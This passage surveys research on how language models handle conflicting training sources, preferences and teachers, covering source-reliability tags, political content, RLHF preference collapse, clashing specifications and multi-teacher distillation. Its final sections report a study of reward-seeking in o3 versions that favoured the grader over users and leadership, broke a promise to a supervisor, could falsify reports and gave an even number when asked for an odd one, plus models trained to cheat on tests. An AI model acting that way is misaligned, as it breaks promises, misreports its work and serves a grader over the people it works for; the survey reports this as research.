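A model already trained on a large part of the internet might handle contradictions differently from one trained from scratch. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four such models, with between 1.2 and 4 billion parameters, on biographies of invented people. Of these people, 1,000 had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer, and another 1,000 had one biography each. Pham and colleagues also trained comparison models on only one biography per person.

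When asked to complete a sentence about someone with two biographies, the models gave the second version in 486 to 503 cases out of 1,000. Nothing in the data favoured either version, so the first presumably accounts for most of the rest. This split is close to the additive baseline.

The models trained on contradictory biographies were also less certain about each person. The even split across 1,000 people did not show this by itself, because a model could produce that split while choosing confidently each time. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Pham and colleagues estimated its prediction after each one. Uncertainty kept falling towards zero in the comparison models, but in the models trained on contradictory biographies it fell at first and then rose again in the last few layers, as probability moved to competing answers.

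A model trained on contradictory statements may still store the version it doesn't give. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines cases in which a model gives an outdated fact although it has also learned the newer one. Adding a date to the question produced the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. Similarly, a woman who votes for her mother's party can usually also say how her father votes.

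### Learning which source is reliable

The training text for Krestnikov's models did not identify who had written each solution. A child may learn that one parent is usually right about football and wrong about directions, and models can learn similar differences between writers if the text is labelled by writer.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave the early demonstration in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about them. Other texts stated who each alias was. Each of these statements began with one of two tags, which were meaningless strings of letters. One tag always came with the correct identity and the other always came with a wrong one. The model could learn which tag was reliable only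 by comparing the statements with the questions and answers, which were in separate texts.

Next, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on statements about new aliases, without questions and answers to check them against. Later questions about these aliases showed that the model had absorbed more from statements with the reliable tag. The difference was small, and noticeable only in models with at least about 1 billion parameters. During the first stage, the model also partly absorbed the wrong identities, although this made its answers slightly worse.

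When asked directly who an alias was, the model did better on statements with a brand-new tag than on those with the tag that had proved reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this result. The experiment is good evidence that a source's record can change how much a model learns from it, but weaker evidence that a good record makes a model trust a source more.

Those new statements didn't contradict one another, but the ones in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) did. The researchers trained a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on texts in which two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, further texts without a source confirmed one description or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20.

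| How often the other texts confirmed TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Here the model's answers mostly match the more reliable source, even though both sources described each of the 20 chatbots. If the model had only matched frequencies, its answers would have been evenly divided in every row. It must have learned something general about TechNews from the 40 chatbots and applied it to the other 20. But the table counts answers, not probabilities, so a modest lean towards TechNews could produce 92% if the model always gave the description to which it assigned the higher probability.

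### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

The style of a text can serve as a label too. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had five biographies in one style and five in another style that gave different facts. When one style was that of a newspaper and the other that of a novel, the model gave the newspaper's facts more probability in 63.9% of the test statements. The figure was 60.7% for newspaper style over social media style, and 59.5% for correct spelling over poor spelling. Newspapers and scientific reports were about equal.

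The models still favored the newspaper facts when Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, which suggests that they weren't just matching the style of the question. Within one family of models, the larger ones had a stronger preference.

Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because it tends to agree with most of their other training text. To test this, they added neutral biographies that supported either the newspapers or the novels. When equal numbers supported each, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine supported the novels for every one that supported the newspapers, the model came to prefer facts written in the style of a novel, even for people with no supporting text.

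This would help a model where the majority is right, but mislead it where a falsehood is widespread and consistent. Li and colleagues showed that agreement with other texts can create or remove such a preference, but they changed the balance only in fine-tuning, so they did not show that the original preference arose that way in pretraining.

### Labels in pretraining and warnings in fine-tuning

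Later work tested source labels in pretraining, on a much larger scale. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), models stored much less of the useful text when seven-eighths of their training data was junk. Adding a marker such as a website's name to the useful texts partly reversed this, even though the models weren't told that the marker meant quality.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model shown each document's web address learned as much from 60 billion tokens (short pieces of text) as an ordinary model did from 100 billion. Showing the model quality scores made no noticeable difference. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that scrambled addresses work as well as real ones, so seeing which documents belong together seems to be enough. These experiments measure how efficiently models learn, not which of two contradictory claims a model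 ends up repeating.

Telling a model that a source is unreliable works much less well than letting the model learn this for itself. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models then answered as if it were true. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this also happened when the documents came from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. When the documents included specific corrections, such as naming the athlete who had really won a race, the models still endorsed the false claims 39.9% of the time on average.

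This contradicts Krasheninnikov and colleagues less than it may seem to. Their model was trained on many examples in which a tag came with wrong information and other texts gave the right answer, whereas a model given only a warning has no such examples. Even with them, their model partly absorbed what the unreliable source said.

### Conflicts within a prompt

Contradictions can also appear in a model's prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. For example, a user might paste in two articles that disagree, or a search tool might supply them. Reading the prompt doesn't change the model, so its response shows how it handles conflicting claims in a prompt, which may differ from how it learned from conflicting texts in training. Training is therefore the closer parallel to growing up with parents who disagree.

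Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. Government sources generally had the most influence, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. In 11 of the 13 models, government sources and newspapers both had more influence than either kind of individual.

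Repetition overturned this ranking in all 13 models, which favoured the social media user when that user's table appeared twice and the government's once. The repetition moved the probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average. Two different users with a table each moved them by 34 points, but listing both users above a single table moved them by only 6. The effect depended mostly on how often the claim appeared and hardly at all on how many people supported it.

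Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to give the same answer with and without repetition, and told it to consider the sources. When a government source contradicted a repeated table with no source, this removed 79% of the effect of repetition and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. They tested only short multiple-choice questions in English and did not let the models reason step by step, so longer answers might give different results.

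Other features of the prompt also matter. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently followed the trustworthy source when two sources disagreed. Llama models tended to follow whichever source came first, while GPT-4o often followed the last. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards a suggested answer even when the prompt said the source of that answer was right 0% of the time.

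*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares 31 models and finds that they are more likely to repeat a memorised fact, rather than a contradictory one in the prompt, if the subject came up often in training. The size of this effect varies between models, and rewording the question can change the result considerably.

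## Language models trained on conflicting values and preferences

When two solutions to a mathematics problem contradict each other, at most one is right, and a large enough model may learn to identify it. Calculation can't settle whether taxes should rise or whether loyalty matters more than honesty, so a model's answers to such questions depend on the views in its sources and on how its developers combine them.

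Language models learn from conflicting sources at every stage of training. Pretraining text contains left-wing and right-wing arguments. In fine-tuning, the people who rate a model's answers disagree, written principles conflict, and models used as teachers may train it toward different behavior.

### Politics in the training text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

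| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, fine-tuning on example dialogues | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, fine-tuning on preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

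The real imbalance may be larger, because the classifiers detected 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones in a test on news articles that people had labelled.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to each model, and collected 2,160 answers per statement to allow for wording and chance. A model scored 1 on an issue if it always supported the policy and −1 if it always opposed it. They scored the documents on the same scale, based on how many supported or opposed each policy. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.88 on average. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and could have been due to chance.

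For OLMo 3, the correlation was above 0.9 after pretraining and rose only to 0.96 after the first stage of fine-tuning, so its political positions seem to have formed early. However, base models answer political questions rather erratically.

As Ceron and colleagues acknowledge, none of this shows that the data caused the models' positions. They did not train a model on a different mixture to see whether its answers changed. The positions expressed in the four pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon2's answers probably match OLMo 3's training text almost as closely as Falcon2's own.

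A high correlation is also consistent with more than one kind of learning. Suppose that 55%, 60% and 65% of the documents support three policies. A model that supports them 55%, 60% and 65% of the time is frequency matching, while one that supports them 75%, 85% and 95% of the time exaggerates every majority. The correlation is 1 in both cases.

### Pooling opposed raters

After pretraining, developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for becoming too different from the model they started with.

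The usual reward model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is an answer's score. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The scores that fit these ratings best differ by the logarithm of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

The gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and chose A 60% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that the standard formula treats all raters as if they shared one underlying preference. Once the reward model has pooled the ratings, no one can tell from its scores whether the raters were split into two opposed camps or were all undecided.

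What the language model does with this gap depends on β, the strength of the penalty. When training has run its full course,

odds of A against B = starting odds × e^(0.405 / β)

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a β of 1 makes the odds 1.5 to 1, which keeps the 60/40 split. With a β of 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general result and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table applies the formula to three majorities, again with equal starting odds.

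| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | Model gives A, β = 0.1 | Model gives A, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

With no penalty, the formula predicts a model that always gives the majority's preferred answer, even if the majority is only 51%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-disappearance of minority views "preference collapse". They cite earlier research in which models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%. The formula describes only the end point of training, so developers who stop early will get a less lopsided model.

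How often the model gives A after this training also depends on how often it gave A before. If it gave A 10% of the time before and β is 1, it will give A about 14% of the time afterwards, even though 60% of raters prefer A.

A model trained only on the ratings of A's supporters would give A nearly every time, and one trained only on those of B's supporters would give B. Weighted by the number of raters, the additive baseline is therefore 60/40. If the answers of a model trained on both groups split 98/2, the minority has lost nearly all its influence, but some of the raters still wanted each answer, so there is no extra loss. The equivalent in families would be 98% of children adopting their mother's party when she has only slightly more influence than their father.

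A model trained on conflicting ratings can give a compromise answer that neither group of raters ranks first. Suppose that half of the raters rank A first, C second and B last, while the other half rank them in reverse. Each answer wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so all three get the same score and training doesn't change how often the model gives each one. If the model gave each answer a third of the time before training, it will still give C a third of the time, although training on either group's ratings alone would have almost eliminated C. The Dutch pupils who chose D66 when their parents supported Labour and the VVD may look similar, but the model still gives C only because the opposing ratings cancel out.

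It can be useful for a model to exaggerate the majority preference among its raters. In the ratings that Slocum and colleagues used for their experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that was probably random error. If 60% of raters recognise the better of two answers, a model that gives it 98% of the time does better than they do. But when raters disagree about values, the same exaggeration means that the model almost never gives the answer a large minority prefers.

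Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that developers can control the variety of a model's answers separately from how close it stays to its starting point. In theory, one setting gives each view a share of the answers that follows the raters' preferences, adjusted for the model's starting odds. But they got the best results from a setting between that one and the usual one, because too much variety lowered the quality of the answers.

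### Keeping groups of raters apart

Developers could also avoid pooling the ratings. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted only 46.9% of their choices correctly, which is worse than chance. They then sorted the ratings into three clusters, without using the true groups, and trained a reward model for each. Accuracy rose to 67.9%. It rose most for the two groups whose choices the pooled model had predicted least accurately, from about 41% to 69% in one and from about 40% to 73% in the other.

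The experiment shows that pooling ratings can discard information they contain about groups. But the raters were simulated and differed mainly over length and style, and Gopinadh and colleagues did not train a language model with the new scores. A developer who did so would still have to choose a reward model for each user, which on political questions could mean telling users what they already think.

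Some of the conflict between raters may come from making them pick a single best answer. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts and could accept as many as they liked. Each prompt had three answers and three judges. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the judges, so picking one would have discarded another that most of them accepted. For example, Malaysians may date the country's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

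Chua and colleagues see this as a sign that several legitimate points of view coexist. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if those acceptances had been spread at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The 79% is good evidence that people will often accept more than one answer, but it doesn't show that they belong to groups with distinct views.

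### Principles that clash

Some developers also write down how they want their models to behave, in documents called constitutions or model specifications, and use these to guide fine-tuning. Principles that sound reasonable on their own can conflict, for example when a user asks for an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters and insists that it contain no moral.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. They put the resulting scenarios, over 300,000 in total, to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each response from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000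 scenarios, and most of the models diverged widely in more than 70,000.

Where the principles gave little guidance, models from different companies tended to favour different things: ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini models, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and Grok. The companies use different data, ratings and principles, any of which could explain why their models differ, so the figure of 70,000 is weak evidence about the effect of conflicting principles.

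The five OpenAI models in the study allow a closer test because OpenAI trained them all to follow the same published specification. All five fell short of the specification in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed little, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues read through such cases and found principles that contradicted each other or had more than one reasonable interpretation.

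Joint failures plausibly point to contradictions in a specification, because if it requires two incompatible things, every response will break one of them. But three AI judges decided what counted as a failure, and any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. The study also had no model trained on a consistent version of the specification, which would be the equivalent of a home where the parents agree, so there is no way to tell how much the conflict weakens each principle's influence.

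### Several teachers, one student

The closest parallel to a child with two parents is a *student* model that learns from a few *teacher* models. In a method called on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. Each teacher normally covers only its own subject, so unlike parents, two teachers seldom instruct the student on the same question. But all the teachers train the same student, so what it learns from one can undo what it learned from another.

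A student could in principle learn two subjects equally well, so averaging would set the baseline too low. The fair comparison is with students that had only one teacher. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, using a 4-billion-parameter student and teachers in mathematics, programming and medicine. The figures are average test scores, in per cent.

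| Teachers | Subject tested | Before training | That subject's teacher only | Both teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and medicine | Mathematics | 15.37 | 44.27 | 45.97 |
| Mathematics and medicine | Medicine | 41.01 | 47.90 | 39.45 |
| Programming and medicine | Programming | 52.97 | 60.91 | 60.53 |
| Programming and medicine | Medicine | 41.01 | 47.90 | 40.75 |
| Mathematics and programming | Mathematics | 15.37 | 44.27 | 46.12 |
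| Mathematics and programming | Programming | 52.97 | 60.91 | 61.24 |

Adding a second teacher barely reduced the student's gains in mathematics and programming, but it eliminated the gains the student would have made in medicine. In both pairings, the student's medical score ended slightly below where it had started.

Tian and colleagues attribute the damage to lessons that pull the student in opposite directions. They had two teachers assess the same answers, then sorted the answers into five groups by how much the teachers disagreed. Between the groups with the least and most disagreement, the share of conflicting lessons rose from 24% to 40% on mathematics questions and from 46% to 76% on medical ones. This is suggestive, but the medical teacher was also twice the size of the others and came from a different developer.

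In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion with teacher models for mathematics, programming and following instructions. Their student model achieved only 35.6% of the improvement made by separate specialists, and fell furthest behind in following instructions. Yet the teachers hardly disagreed, since for 99.4% of tokens the highest probability any teacher gave the token was less than about 2.7 times the lowest. When the researchers left out the most disputed tokens, the student did slightly worse.

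The main problem was that one teacher had very little influence on the student. Instruction-following made up 20% of the prompts but only 1% of the tokens the student learned from, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in the other two subjects. Gao and colleagues corrected for length, gave more weight to the subjects in which the student lagged furthest, and kept the student's feedback up to date. The student then achieved 83.4% of the specialists' improvement. A father who is home only on Sundays may also have little influence on his children, even if he and their mother agree.

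The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Gao and colleagues trained all their teachers from the same model, so there was little disagreement that could do harm. In the other study, the mathematics and programming teachers were also fairly compatible, and the student lost nothing.

Tian and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' method on their own student. With programming and medicine, it raised the medical score from 40.75 to 47.34, close to what the medical teacher had achieved alone. With all three subjects, it lowered the medical score from 41.03 to 38.83. Unequal weight therefore seems to explain some of the damage in medicine, but it can't explain all of it.

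Tian and colleagues' method reduces the influence of one teacher model's training signal where another teacher's signal conflicts with it. With all three subjects, it raised the medicine score to 48.45 without hurting the other two. But an earlier method that uses only one teacher for each answer reached 48.20, so this recovery is only weak evidence that disagreement between teachers had caused the loss.

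### When the grader and the users want different things

In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores a model's answers. Users and developers may want something the grader doesn't reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows the grader's preferences or those of users and developers. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another, while a second copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader's preference.

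Each party got the same amount of text, so a model that weighted the parties by amount of text would favour neither. Højmark and colleagues ran the test on versions from four points in o3's reinforcement learning, none of which had had safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Choices between those other three parties changed much less. The trend was strong on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

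They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task and leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
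| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version did what the grader rewarded 87% of the time in the first case and 91% in the second, an average of 89%. The early version averaged 58%, close to an even split. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, had a similar result. Social learning theory would predict something like this for a child whose rewards all come from one parent. Like any yes-or-no measure, though, the test can't detect extra loss.

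*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the research, describes a case in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. Stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a single party. The method usually identified the right party. But for the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They attribute this to how that model was trained, but the method may also exaggerate the grader's influence somewhat. Such a bias wouldn't easily explain why the influence grew over time.

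Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on tests, and the results from these models also support the method. The training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. But none of these results show how the released o3 behaves, because the versions tested had no safety training.

### How a model differs from a child

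The child of a Democrat and a Republican usually settles on one party, or on none, and gives much the same answer whoever asks. A model doesn't have to settle, since the same copy can write a speech for either party, and rewording a question may change the opinion it expresses. Højmark and colleagues expect a model's tendency to aim for what the grader rewards to vary with context too, so it might be strong in programming tasks and weak in ordinary conversation.

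Percentages mean different things for models and children. If 40% of the children of Blue–Red couples are Blue, each child is either Blue or not. A model that gives the Blue answer 40% of the time is a single learner that can give either answer, so it is more like the whole group of children than like any one of them.

Third outcomes are also harder to define for models than for people. A model that sets out both sides of an argument has taken neither position, but it may have learned both very well, and its developer may have trained it to respond that way. A survey would count a person who did the same as having no preference.

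Children can also influence their parents, and spouses can influence each other, but the teacher models in these experiments stay fixed while the student learns.

Developers can also change how much each source counts, unlike a mother who sees her children only at weekends. They can label the reliable sources, for example. Gao and colleagues multiplied the weight of each instruction-following token by almost 33 because the answers were short, and a developer can make a 98/2 split less extreme by raising β and retraining the model.
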